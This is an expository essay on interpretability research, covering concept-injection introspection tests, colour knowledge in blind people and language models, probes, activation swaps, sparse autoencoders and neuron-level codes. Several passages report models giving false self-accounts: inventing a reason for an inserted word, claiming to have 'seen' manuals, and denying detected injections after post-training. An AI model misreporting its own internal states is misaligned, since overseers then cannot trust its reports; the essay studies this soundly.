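
With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice a thought. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, its answers suggested that it had noticed the concept in just 2 of 50 trials. In one failure, after an injection of the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean was calm.

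In another experiment, Lindsey did not explain injected thoughts to the model. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for bread to the activations before the word, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, although the reason it gave was false.

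Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models detected an injection much more often than they identified the injected concept. At the layer where each rate was highest, Qwen reported detecting a thought in 53.9 per cent of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 13.9 per cent. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". If the model could partly read the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

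The two researchers concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attributed correct names to the injected pattern, which makes the model more likely to say the word. Even the claims of detection should be interpreted carefully, because at one setting Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, though it claimed to detect a thought more often.

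*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this division with evidence from inside another model, Gemma 3 27B, where largely separate parts of the network detected an injection and named the concept. The model could not tell injections from ordinary trials before the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Some of that training also seems to hide the ability, so a model's denial that it detects an injection is poor evidence that it has no usable signal. When the researchers removed an internal direction linked to refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

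Prompts can also have large and sometimes unexpected effects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, while a smaller Qwen model improved.

Even a perfect score on these tests would reveal little about format. A model that correctly reports a thought about bread has reported the content of an internal state, but not whether it represents bread as a single direction in its activations, a pattern spread over many neurons, or something else. Lindsey knew that the injected state was a list of numbers only because he had made it.

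### Judging colours without seeing them

Adults blind from birth and sighted adults share knowledge of which colours are similar, according to studies since 1978, including one by Shepard and Cooper. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues cite these studies in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. The blind participants can't have learned which colours are similar by comparing them, so they probably learned it from language.

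Blind and sighted people don't always use the same knowledge in the same way. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Agreement also varies by topic. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's similarity judgements agreed most closely for verbs for mouth actions and least for birds, which people know largely by their appearance.

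Language models trained only on text are in a similar position, but they also lack touch and hearing. In 2021, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* found that their representations of colour words partly matched the arrangement of colours in human perception. Even simple counts of which words occur together partly matched it. Later studies examined larger models' answers instead. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, musical pitches and other stimuli were. The answers correlated with people's in all six modalities and reproduced the colour wheel. In 2026, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, by Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, found that people could interpret charts whose colours were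 based on GPT-4's ratings, sometimes better than charts based on human ratings.

Systems can reach similar answers in different ways. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. The blind adults, the sighted adults and GPT-4 all gave higher numbers for objects whose makers would want them to be colourful. On average, individual blind people's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted comparison group and at 0.5 with GPT-4's.

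The researchers then compared the difference in colours within each pair, which is a finer test. Blind people's differences correlated with sighted people's (0.51) and with GPT-4's (0.6), but sighted people's correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.23, which was not statistically significant. In their explanations, sighted people often mentioned objects they owned, while blind people reasoned about the maker's aims, such as using bright colours to hold a child's attention. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by referring to the ones it had "seen". As with the addition of 36 and 59, this explanation reads like one a person would write and can't be a true account of how the model got its answer.

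The newest study, *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026), examined models' internal activations for descriptions such as "dark green". It compared the distances between these activations with the distances between the colours in a standard model of human colour perception. It tested five text-only models and one that also processes images. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, most scores for ordinary descriptions were below 0.2. Scores were highest in the early layers and had dropped by about 80 per cent by the final layer. The activations for different languages matched each other more closely than they matched human perception, with average scores of about 0.56 to 0.71 at the input and 0.29 to 0.56 at the final layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour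 in different languages rather than how colours look.

Yet a simple probe on one of these models could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy, even though the overall distances hardly resembled human ones. One reason may be that the distances reflect everything about a description, not just its hue. "Dark green" and "dark red" may have similar activations because they share a word. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure can change under transformations that leave a model's behaviour the same. A model with a low score may therefore still have a human-like arrangement of colours in some part of its activations, and it can still give human-like answers.

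Training on images may bring networks closer to human vision. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) mentions a comparison of 16 networks. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to the fine detail of people's colour similarity judgements.

Agreement between sighted people, blind people and language models is good evidence that they share information about which colours are alike, but much weaker evidence that they store it in the same format. One system might store six colours as angles on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, orange at 60, yellow at 120, green at 180, blue at 240 and purple at 300. Another might store a list of the 15 distances between pairs, such as 60 for red and orange and 180 for red and green. Both systems would agree about how alike the colours in every pair are.

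Teaching both systems a new colour may not distinguish them. If both are told that teal is halfway between green and blue, the first system places it at 210 degrees and calculates that it is 150 degrees from red. The second system's list has no entry for teal, but if the system averages the distances from red to green (180) and from red to blue (120), it also gets 150. The same rule gives the right distance from teal to each of the other colours.

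## Does looking inside a neural network settle its format?

A system that stores six colours as angles can give the same answers as one that stores the fifteen distances between pairs of colours, but anyone who looked inside would see the difference. Researchers can look inside a neural network too, but the numbers there have no labels, and a single layer may produce thousands of them for each word. Researchers have to work out which numbers carry a property, whether the network uses it, and how the numbers encode it. They have good methods for the first two tasks, but their answer to the third still depends on which kinds of code they consider.

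### Reading a property with a probe

Most probes that researchers use to read properties from activations are linear. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add the products and compare the total with a threshold. Researchers train these weights on examples with known answers, without changing the network, and then test the probe on new examples.

A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the hidden activations can recover the property, but it doesn't show that the network uses such a sum. One of the small networks that output only the weight of a ball has the hidden activation (weight, 5 × colour). A probe that multiplies the second unit by 0.2 recovers the colour perfectly. But the network's output depends only on the first unit, so the network never uses the colour, and the second unit therefore doesn't represent it.

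A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Suppose a probe is trained to label each word in a text as a noun or a verb. If the activations merely identify the word, a powerful enough probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a *control task*. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe. Suppose a linear probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 60 per cent on the control, while a more complex one scores 96 and 93. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the network, even though it scores slightly lower on the real task.

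A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be in a form that a weighted sum can't read. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of probe assumes something about how networks encode information, and that researchers never found a generally accepted basis for that choice.

### Answers that don't use what the network encodes

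A language model can encode a property and still answer questions about it badly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six open language models German texts, some by people and some by AI, and asked who had written each. Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred the word for "AI" to the word for "human", and also trained linear probes on the activations at the point where the answer forms.

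The table gives the results as the chance that an AI text ranks above a human one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. *Post-training* is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| Source of the ranking | Chat messages | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median across models) | 83% | 97% | over 99% |
| Program that counts words | 89% | at least 99% | at least 99% |
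| Answers of Qwen3 8B after post-training | 29% | 24% | 49% |

Scores far below 50 per cent mean that something about the texts influenced Qwen's answers, but in the wrong direction. A general bias towards answering "human" couldn't cause this, because it would affect all the texts equally.

The probes seem to have picked up whatever differences in style separated the texts in each collection, so their success doesn't mean that the models had a concept of AI writing. Counting words worked at least as well, and a probe on the chat messages scored about 85 per cent even before the network had processed the words. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper articles tended to rank chat messages the wrong way round.

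Post-training made the models' true-or-false judgements worse on average, but it improved their judgements about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including base models whose answers were poor, and after post-training the models used this information in their answers.

There may be many gaps between what models encode and what they report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence that models can report a limited set of their representations and reason flexibly with them, while much more processing happens automatically.

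### Swapping a state between two inputs

Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing that state. Commonly, they run the network on one input, record some of its activations, and insert them while the network processes a second input. If the output changes, the inserted activations have an effect.

In the ball networks example, one ball is heavy and grey, and the other is light and red. Each network should report 1 for a heavy ball and 0 for a light one. The test replaces the second unit's value for the heavy grey ball with its value for the light red one.

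| Network | Heavy grey ball | Light red ball | After the swap | Output for heavy grey ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful: (weight, 5 × colour) | (1, 0) | (0, 5) | (1, 5) | stays at 1 |
| Mixed: (weight + colour, colour) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | falls from 1 to 0 |

The swap confirms that the colourful network does not use colour. The mixed network subtracts its second unit, which carries only colour, from its first to remove the colour. Changing the second unit therefore changes the reported weight, which could be misread as evidence that the network estimates weight from colour.

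A better test uses new coordinates for the mixed network's activation, with weight defined as the first unit minus the second. The heavy grey ball then has a weight of 1 and a colour of 0. Replacing the weight with 0 gives the activation (0, 0) and the output 0. Replacing the colour with 1 instead gives (2, 1), and the output stays at 1. Both outputs now match the rule "report the weight and ignore the colour".

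Researchers call such a match between a network and a simpler algorithm a *causal abstraction*. They measure it by how often, after a swap, the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A program can search for the new coordinates by adjusting them to make as many swaps as possible succeed. The search would end with different coordinates in the two ball networks, so interventions can distinguish codes that produce identical outputs.

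Swaps can also show where two versions of a model differ. In Laubrock's study, the base version of the model Apertus ranked AI-written textbook summaries above human ones in about 62 per cent of pairs. After the first stage of post-training, the figure was 49 per cent. Halfway through the network, replacing the post-trained version's states for the text with the base version's didn't raise the figure, but replacing the states that came after the text raised it to about 61 per cent. At that depth, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text. In earlier layers, the states for the text also contributed to the difference.

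In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model can first identify Texas and then recall Austin. They found small groups of neurons that handled individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

An effect in one task could still depend on something peculiar to that task. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* therefore sets three requirements for concluding that a model represents a concept: a way to identify the representation, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses it in different contexts. Claude used the same feature for 6 and 9 in sums and in the dates of journal articles, so that feature meets the third requirement better than probes that fail on a new collection of texts.

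### Building a dictionary of features

Researchers use probes and swaps to test for properties they have already thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of candidate properties. The method became popular because many neurons each seemed to respond to unrelated things.

In a simple example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". The pattern for a cat is then (1, 1, 0) and for a chair (1, 0, 1). If the patterns add, a cat on a chair gives (2, 1, 1).

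The autoencoder learns a long list of patterns, its *dictionary*, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In a common version, training minimises

squared error + λ × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

The error is the difference between the activation and the weighted sum. Each s is the strength of one dictionary entry, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using entries. The cat on a chair needs only two entries from a dictionary of cats, chairs and bread, but three if each entry is a single neuron, so the penalty favours the dictionary of objects. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

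The result depends on how many entries the researcher allows. Suppose a tabby cat gives (1, 1, 0.2) and a Siamese gives (1, 1, −0.2). A dictionary with room for only one cat entry will probably use (1, 1, 0), with a small error. A larger one can have an entry for each breed and no error. The first dictionary seems to show that the network has a separate label for "cat", as explicit abstraction requires, but the second describes the same activations without one. Raising λ can have a similar effect to shrinking the dictionary, since a small improvement in accuracy may no longer justify an extra entry.

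In 2024, Anthropic trained three dictionaries on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. One entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to several more specific entries in the larger ones.

Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also contain entries that look meaningful, and the usual overall scores often fail to distinguish these from entries that reflect something the network has learned. A dictionary entry is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by strengthening or removing the pattern and checking how the output changes. But even if strengthening the "cat" pattern makes the network produce text about cats, this doesn't show whether the network represents cats as one category or as several breeds that share most of their pattern.

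### Simple properties take up more room

A dictionary that reproduces activations accurately can still miss something important. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report both simple properties of their inputs, such as whether one particular feature is present, and complex ones, such as whether exactly one of two features is present. The networks learned to report both kinds equally well, but the simple properties accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. Properties that the networks learned earlier also tended to account for more of the variation.

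Suppose a network stores a simple property and a complex one, each of which is 0 or 1 equally often and independently of the other. One unit holds 10 times the simple property, and a second unit holds the complex property. To report the two properties, the network multiplies the first unit by 0.1 and the second by 1. Both properties matter equally to the output, but the simple one accounts for 99 per cent of the variance in the activations. A dictionary that left out the complex property would therefore miss only 1 per cent of that variance.

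The same bias affects comparisons between systems. Two networks that shared the simple property but had entirely different complex ones would seem almost identical in a comparison of the distances between their activations. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, add that the results of such comparisons can change substantially with the choice of layer and measure. The strength of a property in the activations is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and an intervention is a better test.

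### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Swaps and similar tests can still leave many explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It is possible to compute this in several ways, including:

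(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible *circuit*, a subset of its neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they found 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as steps such as "A or B".

One neuron can have more than one interpretation because its activation takes several values, while a logical step is only true or false. To interpret a neuron that responds as in the table, the researcher has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as 1.

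| A | B | Activation | Cut-off at 0.25 | Cut-off at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | | *Meaning* | "A or B" | "A and B" |

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and swapping neurons' states to look for ones that behaved like its steps. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both passed perfectly, fitting the network in a total of 159 ways.

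The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement about how the network works. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but a network could contain two copies of the algorithm. A circuit that works alone may also behave differently when the rest of the network is present. The result that two different algorithms pass every swap is harder to dismiss, because it means the test did not identify the steps the network follows.

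### Mappings that match almost any algorithm

The new coordinates in the mixed ball network came from a simple subtraction. Sutter and colleagues proved more generally that if researchers allow any reversible change of coordinates, however complicated, a network that solves a task can match any algorithm that solves it. The proof relies on a few further assumptions, mainly that every hidden layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

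This is possible because the mapping can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Since each hidden state comes from only one input, the mapping can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would store at that step, and use the result as a coordinate. After a swap, it can produce a hidden state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Anderson's theorem relied on a similar freedom to choose the processes that go with a format.

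The researchers also trained such mappings. In one task, a network saw four items and had to say whether the first two matched each other if and only if the last two did. With linear mappings, the network matched an algorithm that checks each pair separately much less closely in the third layer than in the first. With more powerful mappings, it matched almost perfectly in every layer. Even when the network had random weights, more than 80 per cent of swaps succeeded.

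In a second task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana as the recipient. An algorithm can do this by checking which name is repeated and choosing the other. The most powerful mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

In practice, though, the success rate stayed at about 50 per cent with every mapping for an algorithm that copied the first of the four items before comparing anything. The researchers think their mappings weren't powerful enough in this case.

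The most common reply is to allow only linear mappings, which makes the test informative again. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only late in training, after the model had learned to pick the right name, whereas the most powerful mapping matched at every stage. But a researcher who allows only linear mappings assumes in advance that the code is linear, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some properties in other ways.

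The assumption that properties are encoded linearly has independent support. Each layer starts by computing weighted sums, so it can read a linearly encoded property in one step. Anderson's critics wanted to use independent knowledge of the mind's basic operations to narrow down rival theories, and for an artificial network, researchers know all of these operations. That knowledge justifies trying linear codes first, but several layers in a row can also read more complicated codes.

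Sutter and colleagues also consider requiring a mapping to work on new inputs. Their proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists. That mapping might treat every input as a special case, and it might not be learnable from a limited number of examples. The requirement is a good one, but it has to be demanding, because the mappings for random language models worked on unseen examples of the same kind as their training examples. A harder test would use unfamiliar names or sentence patterns. Researchers can also give a mapping a control task, as they do with probes.

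Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. That would exclude a mapping that itself runs the whole algorithm, but Méloux and colleagues found that even in their tiny networks, choosing by simplicity could not narrow the options to one explanation. They doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

They also suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network, which is reasonable for many practical purposes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which long aimed to break networks down fully into understandable components, now focuses more on near-term safety work and on describing models at several levels of abstraction. But someone who wants to know whether a network uses a picture-like or language-like code needs more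 than an explanation that predicts its behaviour, because explanations based on either code may do that.

### Single neurons or directions across many

Researchers who agree to look for simple codes still disagree about their basic units. A property might correspond to one neuron or to a *direction*, a pattern of activity across many neurons. In 2023, Anthropic concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated things. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more properties to encode than neurons stores them as overlapping directions. Superposition was the main argument for sparse autoencoders.

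In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the belief in superposition was mostly a mistake. In the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped to find, an image classifier called InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, so the car feature wasn't hidden there, and also blames flaws in the network's design. After standard improvements to the design, with the network's size and training data unchanged, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

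For language models, Cammarata's preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B is that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many apparently unrelated responses have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

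Cammarata acknowledges that the figure of 90 per cent depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher who looks only at the strong responses might describe its code as a label for the ship, but with the weak ones included, the code looks more like a graded measure of how closely a text resembles a story about the *Titanic*.

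A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a larger Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. When the second model used a description to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word, the simulation repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

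inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the figures for switching off neurons came from a single model. The author measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each piece of text to keep the rise in error within 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Larger models are therefore less tidy by this measure than the percentages suggest. Even a small number of active neurons wouldn't show what each one stands for, though it would make the job of finding out easier.

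The number of concepts a neuron seems to represent also depends on whether researchers examine what activates it or how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

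They also found that a neuron's output usually keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to a different layer. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons stood for something related to the fact. This is good evidence that individual neurons are useful units, but it doesn't show that they are the only ones. Arora and colleagues found that neurons gave descriptions as compact as those from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

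The structure of a language model suggests that both sides may be partly right. Some layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with 0, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.4, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The result therefore depends on the directions in which the neurons lie.

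Between these layers, the model keeps a running total to which each layer adds its results. No such function acts on the individual numbers in this total, so rotating the total would not change the model's outputs if the weights changed to match. Shone and Dunlap explain that each neuron adds one fixed pattern to the total, at a strength set by its activation. A neuron is therefore a single unit within its layer and corresponds to a direction in the running total.

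### Days of the week on a circle

Some properties need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. This takes two coordinates, as in the clock method for addition, because a single number can't keep all the days in order and also put Sunday next to Monday. When the researchers moved a model's representation to a different point on the circle, the model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Friday changed accordingly.

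Curved arrangements also appear in other tasks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 study in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that a model tracks the length of a line of text by moving along a curve in its activations.

Such findings don't refute the view that networks encode properties linearly. Anthropic researchers distinguish the claim that each feature has only one dimension from the claim that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. They think the second claim matters more. A circle in a plane can satisfy it, because the model can add the plane to its other features. They expect most existing methods to need little change for features with several dimensions, but think researchers would have to start again if features didn't combine this way.

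The circle formed by a network's activations for the days of the week matters to the question of format. A sparse autoencoder with one dictionary entry per day could reproduce each point on the circle using a single entry. Its dictionary would contain seven separate items, like words, without showing that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. A researcher who plotted the same activations would see an analog code, in which nearby days have nearby states.

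Neither description shows which process the model uses. It might rotate the state by 103 degrees to add two days, whatever the starting day, or it might first sort the state into one of seven days and then look up the answer. Moving the state from Friday's position to Saturday's would change the answer from Sunday to Monday in either case. A state halfway between Friday and Saturday would be more informative, because a model that rotates the state should produce one halfway between Sunday and Monday, while a model that sorts first should produce one day or the other.
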